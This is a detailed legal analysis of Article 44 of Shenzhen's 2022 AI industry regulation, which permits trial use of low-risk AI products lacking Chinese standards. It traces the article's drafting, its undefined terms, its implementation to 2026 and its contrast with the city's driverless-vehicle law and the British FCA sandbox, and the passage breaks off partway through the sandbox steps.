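# Shenzhen's 2022 rule on trial use of low-risk AI products that lack national or local standards

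## How Shenzhen came to write the rule, 2020 to August 2022

Article 44 of Shenzhen's AI industry regulation allows tests, experiments and pilot projects with low-risk AI products and services for which China has no national or local standard yet. The products must meet advanced international standards, and the permission does not cover areas that involve national security, the public interest or people's physical safety.

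Shenzhen is a city of more than 17 million people in southern China, next to Hong Kong, and is home to Tencent and Huawei. It is also a special economic zone, one of a few places where the central government applies looser economic rules to attract trade and investment. The standing committee of the city's legislature, the people's congress, adopted a law to promote the AI industry in the zone ("the regulation") on 30 August 2022, and it took effect on 1 November. Most of its 73 articles concern research funding, public data, computing power, talent and ethics. Article 44 is a single sentence in a chapter on finding uses for AI.

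### The power to legislate for a zone

Shenzhen has legislative power as a special economic zone, which lets it pass a kind of law that most Chinese cities cannot. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body of the national legislature, gave the city this power on 1 July 1992, according to China Daily's *40 years on development of rule of law in Shenzhen*.

An ordinary city has much less power to legislate than a special economic zone. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a city divided into districts may legislate on matters such as urban development, ecological conservation, historic preservation and community governance. Its regulations may not contravene national law or the regulations of its province, and the provincial standing committee must approve them before they take effect. Article 84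 separately lets the zones' congresses make regulations "in accordance with the authorization decision" of the national legislature. It has no clause against contravening national law, and the limits on the zones' regulations come from the authorisation.

Shenzhen can make both kinds of law, and its own lawmaking rules set different limits on each (Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress, 2001). Those rules cite the national authorisation as one of their bases. The city's ordinary local regulations need approval from the standing committee of Guangdong, the surrounding province. They must not conflict with the *provisions* of national laws, administrative regulations (those of the State Council, China's cabinet) or Guangdong's regulations. Zone regulations must abide by the Constitution and the *basic principles* of laws and administrative regulations. They may therefore depart from a particular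 national provision if they keep to the basic principles, and the local version then applies inside the zone. Neither law defines a basic principle, so how far zone regulations may depart from national law is a matter of judgment.

Shenzhen's plan for self-driving cars shows how the power can be used. Caixin's *South China City Shenzhen Gets Ready to Give Self-Driving Cars Their Own Plates* (2021) reported that such cars were technically illegal in China because national law required a human driver. Shenzhen drafted a zone regulation that would give them licence plates and let them run on public roads. The city's legislature considered that draft and the AI draft at the same time.

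The AI regulation is the same kind of law, but the standard English translation omits the words that show this. Article 1 of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022) bases the regulation on the "basic principles" (基本原则) of the relevant laws and administrative regulations, a phrase that marks the power to depart from national rules. *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen Special Economic Zone* (2022), the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has only "in accordance with relevant laws and administrative regulations". Shanghai passed its own AI industry law three weeks after Shenzhen, and Article 1 of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022) cites laws and administrative regulations without mentioning their basic principles.

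The phrase is a stock formula, however, so it is little evidence of intent. Shenzhen Government Online, the city's website, carries the same words at the head of a zone regulation on recruiting talent, while an ordinary Shenzhen rule on workplace safety lacks them. The formula shows that Shenzhen could have set aside a national requirement for AI products, but Article 44 doesn't name any requirement that it sets aside.

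### First trial as a way of making policy

The Chinese term for what Article 44 permits is 先行先试, literally "go first, try first", translated here as "first trial". The Chinese government has long used this method, in which one place or project tries something before general rules exist and the central government later decides whether to extend it.

At national level the method has a fixed legal form. In one decision, which Lexis China reproduces in English, the national legislature's Standing Committee changed the approval requirements for certain investments in the free trade zones of Guangdong, Tianjin, Fujian and Shanghai for three years. The legislature would amend the laws concerned if the change proved workable, and otherwise the old provisions would apply again. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), a commentary on the amendment of the Legislation Law, describes such clauses as common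 in these authorisations and notes that the amendment wrote the practice into the Legislation Law, with the further option of renewing the trial. The State Council can likewise suspend parts of its own regulations for a limited time and area.

Shenzhen's zone lawmaking is also a form of trial, in a looser sense. The city's 2001 rules reserve zone regulations for two purposes, one of which is to carry out first trials of new systems. AI policy had its own trials too. By January 2022, China had seventeen national pilot zones for AI, including Shenzhen. A policy compilation by 斯百德产业政策研究院 (2022), an industrial policy institute, describes these zones as areas for technology demonstrations, policy experiments and social experiments.

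The phrase "first trial" therefore has two uses in the history of Article 44. In the official explanation that accompanies the regulation, which CSET also translated, the drafters call the whole regulation a first trial because Shenzhen legislates on AI before the country does. The national legislature can learn from this experiment in lawmaking whatever happens to any product. Article 44 then permits first trials of individual products, which need somebody to bring a product forward. It does not include the national model's time limit or its choice between amending the law and going back to the old one.

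### Standards, and whether a product needs one

Article 44 applies where no national or local standard exists. Products without such a standard could generally be sold even if Article 44 did not exist, although its wording seems to imply otherwise.

A standard in this sense is a published technical specification. China's Standardization Law, in force in its present form since 2018, recognises five kinds, according to who issues them:

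| Kind of standard | Who issues it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| National | Central authorities | Mandatory or recommended |
| Industry | The central ministry for a sector | Recommended |
| Local | Provincial authorities and some cities | Recommended |
| Group | Industry associations and similar bodies | Voluntary |
| Enterprise | A company, for its own products | Binds the company once it declares that it follows the standard |

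Mandatory standards are the only standards that can keep a product off the market. Nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that falls short of one, while the state only encourages the use of recommended standards. A company whose product has no national, industry or local standard can write an enterprise standard, publish the product's main performance figures and sell it on that basis. Under the Product Quality Law, an industrial product that could endanger health, people or property must meet the general requirement of safety even if no national or industry standard exists for it.

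A separate approval regime can keep a new product off the market. Medical devices need registration, and Caixin's *Shenzhen Pushes Forward Legislation on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reported that new cars need a place on an official list. A missing standard can matter a great deal under such a regime, because the reviewing body has nothing to measure the product against. It can also matter when a hospital or city department will not buy a product that lacks a standard.

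This leaves some doubt about how much Article 44 adds. Permission to run a pilot gives little new to a company whose office software needs no approval. For a product that does need approval, the article would make a difference only if it overrode the approval rule, and nothing in its text says that it does. Judging from the surrounding law, its most likely practical value is reassurance, because an official or public buyer who agrees to a trial can cite a legal basis for it. The drafters' explanation lists the clause under innovations in "product access" (the conditions on which a product may enter the market) but does not identify any product that the lack of a standard had kept out.

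### From the reform plan to the adopted text

The regulation began with an instruction from Beijing. In October 2020 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council issued a 2020–2025 plan for comprehensive reform in Shenzhen. According to the drafters' explanation, the plan required the city to take the lead in exploring emerging fields, including AI, self-driving vehicles, big data, biotechnology and health care. The South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen aims to be China's artificial intelligence hub with special guideline* lists freedom to legislate for emerging industries among the privileges Shenzhen received.

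The drafters gave two further reasons for a law. The first was that they wanted Shenzhen to become a world-class base for AI companies. The second was that AI had raised problems of security, privacy and fairness while China had no national law on the AI industry. They summed up their approach as "comprehensive promotion and reasonable and necessary regulation", and the law's contents also put promotion first.

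According to China Briefing's *Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), city policymakers put the AI law on a list of 222 key tasks for 2021. They submitted a draft on 28 June 2021, the same day the city's congress held its second review of the self-driving car rules. Deng's *Shenzhen, China's Silicon Valley, plans to turbocharge local AI development* quotes the congress as saying that the AI draft would "play a leading role as a pilot project" for national legislation. The congress published the draft on 14 July and took comments by email until 30 July.

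Reports from the time give the main points of the draft. DataGuidance's *Shenzhen* (2021), a legal news notice based on the city's press release, has the most detail on approvals and trials, while Deng and China Briefing add the clauses on health care and procurement. Comparing these reports with the adopted text shows a clear change of emphasis.

| Subject | The 2021 draft, as reported | The regulation of August 2022 |
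|---|---|---|
| Approval for the market | A shorter approval chain and cycle for AI products and services | No equivalent clause |
| Trials | Support for pilot trials of low-risk AI products and services | Article 44, with its conditions on standards and its excluded areas |
| Medical AI | Encouragement for medical institutions to simplify reviews, for faster approval of product tests | Article 46: encouragement to recognise one another's ethics reviews of device trials |
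| Public sector | Public bodies to lead in using AI and to give it priority in procurement | Article 38: public bodies to lead in using AI, with no mention of procurement priority |

The first row matters most for Article 44, which is what remained of a larger plan to ease market entry. The draft combined trials of low-risk products with a promise of quicker approval for AI products in general. The final text kept the trials but dropped the promise. Its closest equivalent is Article 45, which lowers barriers to entry for technologies such as 5G and the internet of things. In their explanation, the drafters still refer to exploring a "product access system" suited to AI, but the only measure they then describe is the trial clause.

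It is less clear whether the trial clause itself became narrower. The reports show that the draft limited trials to low-risk products. They don't mention the requirement to meet international standards or the excluded areas, but a press summary could easily omit such details. According to China Briefing, the draft included limited testing of low-risk AI by health care institutions, which the final article does not name.

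On medical AI, the South China Morning Post correctly reported in September 2022 that legislators had deleted a fast-track review system for approving tests of medical products. It also reported that the final regulation "simply encourages" medical institutions to adopt AI tools, but the regulation does more than that. Under Article 46, the city also encourages medical institutions to accept one another's ethics reviews of clinical trials for registered devices, expressly to make trials of AI devices more efficient, and it allows registration inspection reports from third-party laboratories that the national regulators recognise. Accepting one another's ethics reviews could save time for a company running a trial at several hospitals, but neither measure changes who approves the device.

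Neither the drafters' explanation nor the press reports give an official reason for the cuts. One plausible guess is that, because approval of medical devices involves national regulators, the city's legislators preferred to leave the core of the national system alone, even though a zone regulation may depart from national provisions. A later development fits this guess but does not prove it. In June 2025, according to MLex's *AI medical device mechanism, public data highlighted in reforms in China's Shenzhen* (2025), central authorities issued opinions under which Shenzhen is to develop a mechanism for the admission and use of AI-assisted medical devices.

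Other changes to the draft bear on oversight. China Justice Observer's *Shenzhen to Issue China's First Local Regulations on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a clause on "inclusive and prudent supervision" of the industry, on the principle of encouraging innovation. Article 10 of the final text keeps this clause and adds graded and categorised supervision, meaning that strictness depends on an application's risk and type. The draft also listed ethical risks for developers to assess. A second DataGuidance notice, also titled *Shenzhen* (2021), gives the list, which ranged from AI acting outside the limits people had planned for and could control to the loss of social trust. Article 72 of the final text has a shorter and more conventional list of interests to protect, such as public security and personal rights, and prohibits some practices outright, including discrimination against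 users and price discrimination by algorithm.

The standing committee passed the regulation fourteen months after receiving the draft. A week later, the city government's website carried an English-language story from Shenzhen Daily, *Legislation allows city to pilot AI products and services* (2022). The story led with Article 44, one of the regulation's 73 articles.

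## What the enacted text allows and excludes

Article 44 sets conditions on a product's area of use, its status under Chinese and foreign standards, and its level of risk. The regulation does not define any of the article's key terms, so their meaning has to come from the Chinese wording and the other articles.

### The excluded areas

Article 44, as adopted by the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress, excludes areas (领域) rather than individual products. It rules out areas that "involve" (涉及) national security, the public interest or citizens' personal safety. "Involve" requires only a connection, so even a harmless product seems to fall outside the article if it is used in one of those areas. The legislators used a narrower verb in Article 72, which bans products that "endanger" (危害) national security or the public interest.

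"Public interest" is the hardest of the three to define. Article 71 requires providers to explain their algorithms in commercial fields "involving the public interest", so the regulation treats some ordinary business as a matter of public interest, without specifying which. A broad reading of the exclusion would cover much of what the rest of the chapter promotes, because Articles 38 to 40 encourage AI in the courts, health care, education, transport, policing and emergency rescue, all of which plainly involve the public interest. A narrower reading would exclude only areas where a failed trial could hurt the public. This suits a law meant to promote the industry, but the wording supports it less.

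Personal safety (人身安全) means bodily safety, so this exclusion doesn't apply to a product that could at worst lose its users money or leak their data. Such a product may still not qualify as low-risk.

### A standard abroad but none in China

CSET's English translation of Article 44 refers to products that "have not yet formulated" standards, but in the Chinese text it is "the state" and "localities" (国家、地方) that have not yet set them. The Chinese wording leaves unclear whether an industry standard, which a central ministry issues, disqualifies a product from trial use. It does if "the state" means any central authority, but not if the phrase is short for "national standards". Article 8 lists national, industry, local and group standards separately, which slightly favours the second reading, because the drafters could have added industry standards to Article 44 and did not.

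The article also does not specify how closely a standard must fit the product. For example, it is unclear whether a general standard for speech recognition would cover a device that writes up meetings. The article does not distinguish mandatory standards from recommended ones either.

The words "not yet" make the lack of a standard a temporary condition. Under Article 8, the city's market regulator is to build up a system of local AI standards with the Shenzhen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology ("the bureau"), the city's main department for the AI industry. Each new product standard would take another type of product out of Article 44. The article does not address whether a pilot already running could then continue.

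A qualifying product must also meet "international advanced product standards or specifications". The regulation doesn't list any, name a body that issues them or specify what proof a company needs. "Specifications" could include documents from industry groups as well as the International Organization for Standardization. The word "product" narrows the choice, since a standard for how a company manages its use of AI is not obviously a product standard.

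The two conditions on standards limit the article to a small group of products: those that have an international standard but no Chinese one. A product with no standard anywhere does not qualify. The article is therefore best suited to the period after an international standard is issued and before China issues its own.

### Low risk without a definition

Article 66 is the only provision on levels of risk. It requires city departments to adjust their supervision to an application's risk level, its setting and the scale of its effects. Supervision involves advance assessment and risk warnings for high-risk applications, and advance disclosure and later tracking for medium- and low-risk ones. The article gives no criteria for distinguishing the levels and leaves the grading rules to a separate measure from the city government. When the regulation took effect, a company therefore could not determine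 from its text whether a product was "low-risk".

Article 44 allows trial use of low-risk products but not medium-risk ones, while Article 66 puts both in one group for supervision. A grading measure written only to implement Article 66 could therefore omit the distinction that Article 44 requires.

Article 44 refers to low-risk *products and services*, while Article 66 grades *applications*. The same transcription software might take notes in a sales meeting or in a police interview, where an error could do far more harm. The software could therefore have two risk levels under Article 66, and Article 44 provides no way to choose between them.

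The term "low-risk" presumably rules out some products beyond those in the excluded areas, since the drafters would not otherwise have needed it. A tool that ranks job applicants may be one example. It doesn't threaten anyone's bodily safety, but it could discriminate on a large scale, so an official could reasonably refuse to call it low-risk.

### What counts as a trial, and what the article leaves out

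The rule permits tests (测试), experiments (试验) and pilots (试点), and ends the list with "and so on" (等). These methods range from laboratory bench tests to use by real customers, and the same conditions apply to all of them. A company rarely needs legal permission to test office software in its own building, so the permission matters most for pilots.

Article 44 uses the verb "allow" (允许) without a subject, and it doesn't specify who gives permission or who may run a trial. Under Article 43, by contrast, the bureau "shall" regularly publish a list of the city's needs for AI and invite suppliers to meet them. Article 44 puts no such duty on any department, so a company could not use it to demand a site, a partner or a decision.

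Most of what a company or a regulator would need to know is missing:

- who decides that a product meets the conditions, and how a company applies
- how long a trial may last and how many people it may involve
- whether the company must report results or accidents
- who pays if the product causes harm
- what follows a successful trial, whether sale, a new standard or nothing at all

Articles 6, 56 and 70 fill a few of these gaps in general terms, but none of them mentions first trials. Article 6 gives the bureau the lead on the AI industry, which makes it the obvious first contact, though other departments keep their own responsibilities. Under Article 56, the city is to explore insurance for AI products and services. Article 70 encourages people to report violations to the bureau.

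This silence could mean that companies judge for themselves whether they qualify and then go ahead, or that the article is a statement of policy with no practical effect until some department writes a procedure. The wording slightly favours the first reading. Article 66 calls for a further measure and Article 44 does not, which suggests that the legislators did not think Article 44 needed one. But under that reading, a company would still want the grading rules that Article 66 left for later to decide whether its product is "low-risk".

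### Duties that continue during a trial

Article 44 does not exempt a trial from any other rule. The rest of the regulation therefore applies to it, as does national law.

Article 66 still requires disclosure before use and tracking afterwards for low-risk applications, but it does not specify what a company must disclose or to whom. Article 72 is more demanding. It requires anyone who develops or applies AI to check it against ethics and safety norms and assess its possible harm to national interests, public security, commercial order and personal rights. It makes no exception for low-risk products or pilots. However, the company makes this assessment itself, and the article does not require it to show anyone the result.

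Article 72's bans apply in trials as they do elsewhere. Besides the discrimination and unfair pricing already mentioned, the article prohibits violations of privacy, products that harm physical or mental health, and unlawful uses of deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for AI-generated or altered media. It sets no penalties of its own and refers to the Civil Code and to national laws on security, personal information and consumer protection. Article 44 also sets no penalty for running a trial with a product that fails its conditions, so a company that did this would be penalized only if it broke some other rule.

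Under Article 36, the city government is to promote platforms that test an AI product's functions, security and reliability and assess its ethical and safety risks. A report from one of these platforms might support a claim that a product meets an international standard or carries little risk. Article 44 does not require such a report, and Article 36 does not oblige anyone to use the platforms.

### Permission to try and permission to sell

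Some accounts describe Article 44 as a rule on market access. Bird & Bird, an international law firm, wrote that the regulation creates "an innovative product access system", then correctly described the rule as one on testing and piloting. The firm's wording closely follows the official interpretation, where the drafters present the clause under the words "make innovations in product access".

Article 44 allows trial use of a product but does not mention general sale. A company that completes a pilot under the article gains no certificate, no place on a list and no new right to sell. Under a market-access rule, by contrast, a company whose product qualifies can generally sell it to any willing buyer for as long as the product complies.

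Article 44 has no sales ban, catalogue or fine, although Shenzhen's legislators had passed an access rule for self-driving cars two months earlier. The version of that law now in force bars the sale of any self-driving car that is not in a national or city catalogue. A seller who ignores the ban faces confiscation and a fine of three to five times the car's value.

The interpretation's heading overstates its content. The access system that the drafters wanted to explore did not yet exist. They meant to build it "on the basis of graded and categorized supervision", but the city had not yet written the grading rules. The trial clause is best read as a first step towards an access system. Shenzhen Daily accurately reported in September 2022 that the city would permit "testing, experiments and trial use".

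### Three invented cases

The three products below are hypothetical examples. The first is a desk device that records office meetings and writes the minutes. The second is software that marks suspected tumours on CT scans for a radiologist to check. The third is a small, slow delivery vehicle with no driver or cab.

| Condition | Office transcription device | Diagnostic imaging software | Driverless delivery vehicle |
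|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the excluded areas | Passes in an ordinary office | Fails: personal safety | Fails on public roads; undecided on a closed site |
| No national or local standard | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Meets an advanced international standard | Undecided until the company names one | Undecided until the company names one | Undecided until the company names one |
| Low risk | Probably passes | Probably fails | Probably fails on public roads; undecided on a closed site |
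| Takes the form of a test, experiment or pilot | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The transcription device comes closest to qualifying. In a private company's office, it threatens nobody's safety and has little to do with national security or the public interest. The same device might well involve national security in a government office that discusses confidential matters. It is less clear whether the device lacks standards, because general ones may already cover its electrical parts or speech recognition, and Article 44 doesn't specify whether these would count. The device also records people's voices, so the company would have to assess the privacy risk under Article 72. Most officials would probably still call it low-risk, but they would have no definition to rely on.

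The imaging software does not qualify for trial use because a patient could die if it misses a tumour. It still belongs to an area that involves personal safety even if a radiologist lowers the risk by checking every scan.

National rules on medical devices are consistent with this. The national regulator defines AI medical software as standalone software that uses AI on data from medical devices for a medical purpose, according to Mok's *Guiding Principles for Classifying and Defining Artificial Intelligence Medical Software Products* (2021). Software that looks for tumours on CT scans fits this definition. The regulator's guidelines classify such software by its intended use and the maturity of its algorithm, according to *AI Medical Devices and SaMDs* (2021), a summary by the consultancy Cisema. China sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and a draft inspection guide from Beijing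 places standalone AI software that counts as a medical device in the two higher-risk classes.

The maker would have to rely instead on Article 46, which encourages hospitals to use AI for image processing and decision support but leaves national registration in place. The regulation therefore promotes this kind of software in Article 46, although another article in effect excludes it from first trials.

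A low-speed delivery vehicle does not qualify for trial use on public roads, because it could hit someone. Its low speed makes a serious injury less likely but does not eliminate the risk to personal safety. A company that wants to test one on the road has to use separate rules, such as Longgang district's trial measures for low-speed vehicles without a seat or cab, under which it applies to the district's industry bureau.

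Article 44 does not say whether a company can avoid the exclusion by keeping the public out, for example by running a trial in a fenced warehouse yard where workers still walk about. Good barriers might be enough if "area" means the physical setting of the trial, but not if it means a field of activity, such as driverless transport. The second, stricter reading is more natural because the article's word, 领域, normally means a field of activity.

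### What the permission adds

The transcription device is the product most likely to qualify under Article 44, but its maker needs the article least, because it can already sell the device under its own published standard as long as the device meets any applicable mandatory standards. The imaging software and the road vehicle do face legal barriers, but Article 44 excludes both.

This pattern follows from how China uses mandatory standards. Article 10 of the *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017), translated by SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, gives their purposes as protecting health, life, property, national security and the environment, and meeting basic needs of economic and social management. Shenzhen's Article 44 excludes national security, personal safety and the public interest, which overlap with most of those purposes. This leaves mainly products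 for which any standard would only be a recommendation.

Taken literally, Article 44 is stricter about trials than national law is about sales. A company that relies on it for a pilot must meet an international standard, which national law does not require of a company that sells under its own standard. The maker of the transcription device could therefore fail Article 44's test and still lawfully sell the device across China, though it would owe compensation if the device fell short of its own published standard.

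Even the reassurance Article 44 offers public buyers is uncertain. A public library manager who wanted to try the transcription device could cite the article, but a cautious manager would first want someone to confirm that the device is low-risk and that a library does not involve the public interest, and the article does not name anyone who can do so.

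## What Shenzhen did with the rule, November 2022 to December 2026

After the regulation took effect, Shenzhen published hundreds of tasks for which it wanted AI products, but signs that it prepared for first trials under Article 44 are much harder to find. The city also ran a separate, far more detailed system for testing driverless vehicles.

### Who was responsible

Article 44 names no authority, so responsibility for it falls by default to the bureau under Article 6. The bureau also had to draft a development plan for the industry. Article 62 required it to report in the first half of each year on how it had carried out the previous year's plan. The regulation does not require these reports to cover first trials, so the bureau could meet its reporting duties without counting them.

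Much of the work that Article 44 depends on fell to other bodies. The city government had to write the grading measure and set up an AI ethics committee, and the market regulator was to lead on local standards. No department was required to coordinate this work for a company that wanted to run a trial.

Article 65 also assigned the ethics committee's daily work to the bureau. The bureau, which was responsible for the industry's growth, would therefore have run the office of the committee that supervised the industry's ethics.

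### The grading measure and the ethics committee

Neither the grading measure nor the ethics committee was ready when the regulation took effect on 1 November 2022. Shenzhen Daily's *Sets of regulations take effect* (2022) reported the next day that the government was to set up the committee.

A news search found no public record of the grading measure, but this is weak evidence because a city can issue a measure with little press coverage. *AI立法地方探路* (张, 张 and 李, 2026), a report in the state magazine Outlook Weekly, is also consistent with there being no such measure. It describes other places drafting AI laws that kept the supervision model of the 2022 Shenzhen and Shanghai regulations and added more detail on how to grade risks. For Shenzhen's part in that model, it cites the regulation itself and mentions no later measure. If the city never wrote one, "low-risk" still has no official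 definition.

Web and news searches turned up no public record of the ethics committee either. The lack of a record is stronger evidence here, because publishing was part of the committee's job. Under the regulation of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress, it was to issue practice guides, white papers and collections of good examples from companies, study AI's effects on employment, and check whether companies followed ethics norms. The committee could still exist and meet without publicity.

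The city may also have waited for national rules on AI governance, which were still being developed. Article 65 requires it to set up the committee in line with those rules. In May 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began a trial of AI ethics review, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The trial starts in provinces that have a national pilot zone for AI innovation and application. Shenzhen has such a zone, so Guangdong presumably qualifies. A provincial system could take over some of the work that the regulation gave to the city's committee.

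The committee would have affected first trials through the norms it developed, though it would not have approved the trials themselves. Article 72 requires companies to follow AI ethics and safety norms, and Article 65 tasks the committee with developing such norms for the city. Without the committee, a company running a trial would have to look to national norms or write its own.

### Scenario lists and the pilots that came from them

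The city's record is clearest on Article 43, which requires the bureau to publish lists of "scenarios", specific tasks for which somebody wants an AI product. Six national ministries and agencies had encouraged such lists in 2022, and Shenzhen made them a legal duty the same year, 张 and colleagues report. By July 2026 the city had published five batches totalling nearly 300 scenarios, according to Shenzhen Special Zone Daily's *全链自主创新 全域场景落地* (2026).

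The fourth list, 深圳市人民政府's *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第四批）*, begins with 50 scenarios for government services. In the first, the city's government services and data bureau asks for an assistant that answers residents' questions and guides them through applications. The bureau wants more than 90% of the answers to be accurate and more than 90% of users to rate the system well, and it lists a contact official's name and telephone number. The second scenario is care for the elderly, including safety monitoring and health services.

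A company that answers such a call gets a partner, a place to try its product and a target to meet, none of which Article 44 provides. According to Shenzhen Special Zone Daily, the city publishes a scenario, supports development and a pilot, secures funding and then spreads the product more widely. Companies therefore do pilot AI products in Shenzhen, but a pilot under this programme is not evidence that anyone used Article 44.

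Some of these pilots could hardly have used Article 44, which excludes areas involving personal safety or the public interest. Safety monitoring for elderly people involves personal safety, and most government services involve the public interest, at least on a broad reading. The city invited companies into both areas anyway, which suggests that its departments did not think they needed Article 44 to try AI. Under Article 38, public bodies were already supposed to take the lead in using AI.

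The same newspaper names several of the city's AI products:

- a system that assists judges at Shenzhen's intermediate court
- a regional weather forecasting model
- a critical-care model that pulls together a patient's treatment record in five seconds
- translation devices in more than 6,000 taxis

The newspaper does not connect any of these products with Article 44. The court system and the critical-care model would fall under Article 44's exclusions. The taxi device is the closest match, because a mistranslated address rarely hurts anyone, but the newspaper describes it as a product in ordinary use and does not mention a trial or a missing standard.

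The city's legislature inspected how the regulation was working. An official of its planning and budget committee told 张 and colleagues that the regulation had brought clear results in government services, city management, public services and the courts. The inspection also found that, to some extent, the city put more effort into publishing scenarios than into using them. The legislature recommended improvements, and the official said the city adopted them in its later policies for becoming an "AI pioneer city".

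The article does not date the inspection, but it probably took place before 3 March 2025, when the bureau issued an action plan with "AI pioneer city" in its title. The official's quoted remarks do not mention Article 44. An official reviewing the law's achievements might well have mentioned a successful first trial, but a short magazine quotation can't show that there wasn't one.

That action plan, reproduced by the technology trade site Laoyaoba, covers 2025 and 2026. Its goals were to make Shenzhen the most open city for AI scenarios and to bring the number of AI companies above 3,000. In September 2026 the bureau and two other departments issued a plan for 2026 to 2028 with 23 tasks. According to 王 (2026), in the Southern Metropolis Daily report *深圳新目标！到2028年AI核心产业规模超3000亿元*, it includes support for opening up more scenarios and for building a national base for pilot-scale testing of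 AI applications. The city's core AI industry had revenue of about 220 billion yuan in 2025, and the plan's target is more than 300 billion by 2028.

In February 2025 Shenzhen officials also announced a fund of 10 billion yuan (about US$1.4 billion) for AI and robotics, and subsidies for up to 60% of a company's computing costs, capped at 10 million yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's tech hub Shenzhen to launch 10 bln yuan fund* (2025). Such a subsidy can help a company get to a pilot, but it is unrelated to whether the product has a standard.

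### The separate route for driverless vehicles

Shenzhen's regulation on driverless vehicles took effect on 1 August 2022, three months before the AI regulation. The bureau has duties under both, but the driverless vehicle regulation contains nearly everything that Article 44 leaves out. The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress amended it in May 2026, and the amended version has separate procedures for testing a car on public roads and for selling it.

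| | Testing or demonstration on public roads | Sale through the city's own catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The organisation that runs the test and answers for it | The manufacturer |
| Who decides | City departments confirm the application, and the traffic police issue a temporary plate | The bureau |
| What the applicant must show | What the city's detailed testing rules require | That the car meets Shenzhen's local standard, through a review by the bureau and then tests at a laboratory the bureau accepts |
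| Limits on use | Only roads, areas and times that the city has published | Any limits the bureau sets on where and how people may use the car |
| Penalties | For testing without permission: seizure of the car and a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan | For getting a listing by fraud or bribery: loss of the listing, a fine of 500,000 to 1 million yuan and a three-year ban on new applications |

The law also protects people who take part in a trial or are nearby. Test vehicles must carry commercial insurance. An organisation that carries passengers or goods in a demonstration must give the passengers and the owners of the goods a written warning of the risks, and it may not carry dangerous goods. The car's equipment must record at least the 90 seconds before an accident or fault, including video from inside and outside the car, and keep the data for at least 30 days.

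The legislature has since loosened some of the rules. Under the 2022 text, only fully automated cars could run without a driver, while "highly automated" cars, the next level down, needed both a driver and manual controls (Ma, 2022, *Shenzhen eliminates human controls requirement for fully automated vehicles*). Since 1 July 2026, highly automated cars may also run without a driver, though most must still have manual controls. Any car without a driver must stay on roads chosen by the traffic police. The amendments also direct city departments to support batch testing of cars that share a model, design and system, and let the government explore opening the whole city to road tests.

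Risk justifies some of the difference from Article 44. A car can kill a pedestrian and office software generally can't, so a law on cars needs plates, insurance and fines that would be excessive for a trial of transcription software. But a company with a low-risk product would also benefit from knowing where to apply and what a successful trial leads to, and the driverless vehicle law shows that Shenzhen's legislators knew how to write such provisions.

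The two laws also treat a missing standard differently. Before the bureau can list a car in the city's catalogue, it has to organise the drafting of a local standard, the market regulator has to approve the standard, and the car has to meet it. A company that tests a driverless car can therefore work towards a standard and a listing. Under Article 44, a product is eligible for a trial because it lacks a standard, and nobody has to write one afterwards, so a company that completes a first trial may still have no standard for its product.

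### Later rules on standards, small firms and risk

In January 2025 Shenzhen's market regulator published a draft zone regulation on standards, *深圳经济特区标准化条例（征求意见稿）* (2025), and took comments until 28 February. The draft has no first-trial clause. Under it, the city would deal with missing standards mainly by producing them faster. It would encourage industry associations and research institutes to write group standards where none existed, and it could give priority to local standards that new industries needed. Faster work on local standards would shrink the range of products that Article 44 covers, but new group standards would not.

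For technology that was still developing, the draft adds a "guiding technical document", which would normally last no more than three years and be replaced by a local standard once the technology was ready for one. The draft defines these documents separately from standards, so a product covered only by such a document would arguably still lack a standard and could remain eligible for a first trial. The company and the city could then assess the product against the document during the trial. Article 44 relies on international standards for this purpose but doesn't name any. The draft itself does not connect these documents to Article 44 trials.

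Small firms gained a more direct advantage in 2026. The standing committee of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress revised the city's regulation on small and medium-sized businesses, and the new version took effect on 1 November. According to Southern Metropolis Daily, the city's industry department must now give these firms priority, other things being equal, when it offers chances to test and demonstrate AI. City and district governments must also put qualifying products from small firms in a catalogue of recommended innovative products.

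The priority rule applies only between equal candidates, so a large company with a better proposal would still win. It covers opportunities that the department already has to offer, so it adds to the scenario programme. It doesn't exempt a small firm's product from any standard or approval.

A draft national standard could do more for Article 44 than either of these measures, because it offers a way to define low risk. The secretariat of China's national committee for cybersecurity standards released it for comment on 15 July 2026. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) explains that developers and operators would first classify an AI application by the setting in which people use it, the task it performs, and how capable and autonomous it is. They would then grade the likelihood and severity of harm on five levels: low, general, relatively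 serious, major and extraordinarily major.

This method would ease one of the problems with Article 44. Because it takes the setting into account, a company whose product is riskier in some places than in others would have a published way to show the difference. However, the lowest level may be hard to reach, because the draft covers harms to computer systems, information, the physical world, people's thinking and ethics, and the highest result determines the overall level. A device that could never injure anyone might still miss the lowest level because it records private conversations.

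Shenzhen would also have to decide how the five national levels fit its three. An application at the second national level, "general", might count as either low- or medium-risk in Shenzhen, and only low-risk products qualify for first trials. Officials could settle this in the city's grading measure, or use the national levels when a company asks about a trial.

China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and calls the consultation unusually long. The year is probably an error for 2026, since 13 September 2026 was 60 days after the draft's release.

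## Whether the rule is a regulatory sandbox and whether it loosens oversight

Article 44 is not a regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, a regulator admits named companies to test products for a limited time under agreed safeguards, usually relaxing some rules for them while watching the tests closely. Article 44 relaxes no rules, so on paper it loosens oversight very little. But it also doesn't provide for close monitoring, and it gives officials no sure way to learn that a trial is under way.

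### How a sandbox works

The sandbox model comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain. The FCA opened its sandbox to applications in June 2016. By the time it reviewed the first year, it had received 146 applications and accepted 50, of which 41 had gone on to testing, according to *Financial Conduct Authority outlines lessons learned*.

The process now has five main steps, which the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* sets out:

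1. The company applies with a testing plan. It has to show that its product is new, benefits consumers and needs the sandbox.
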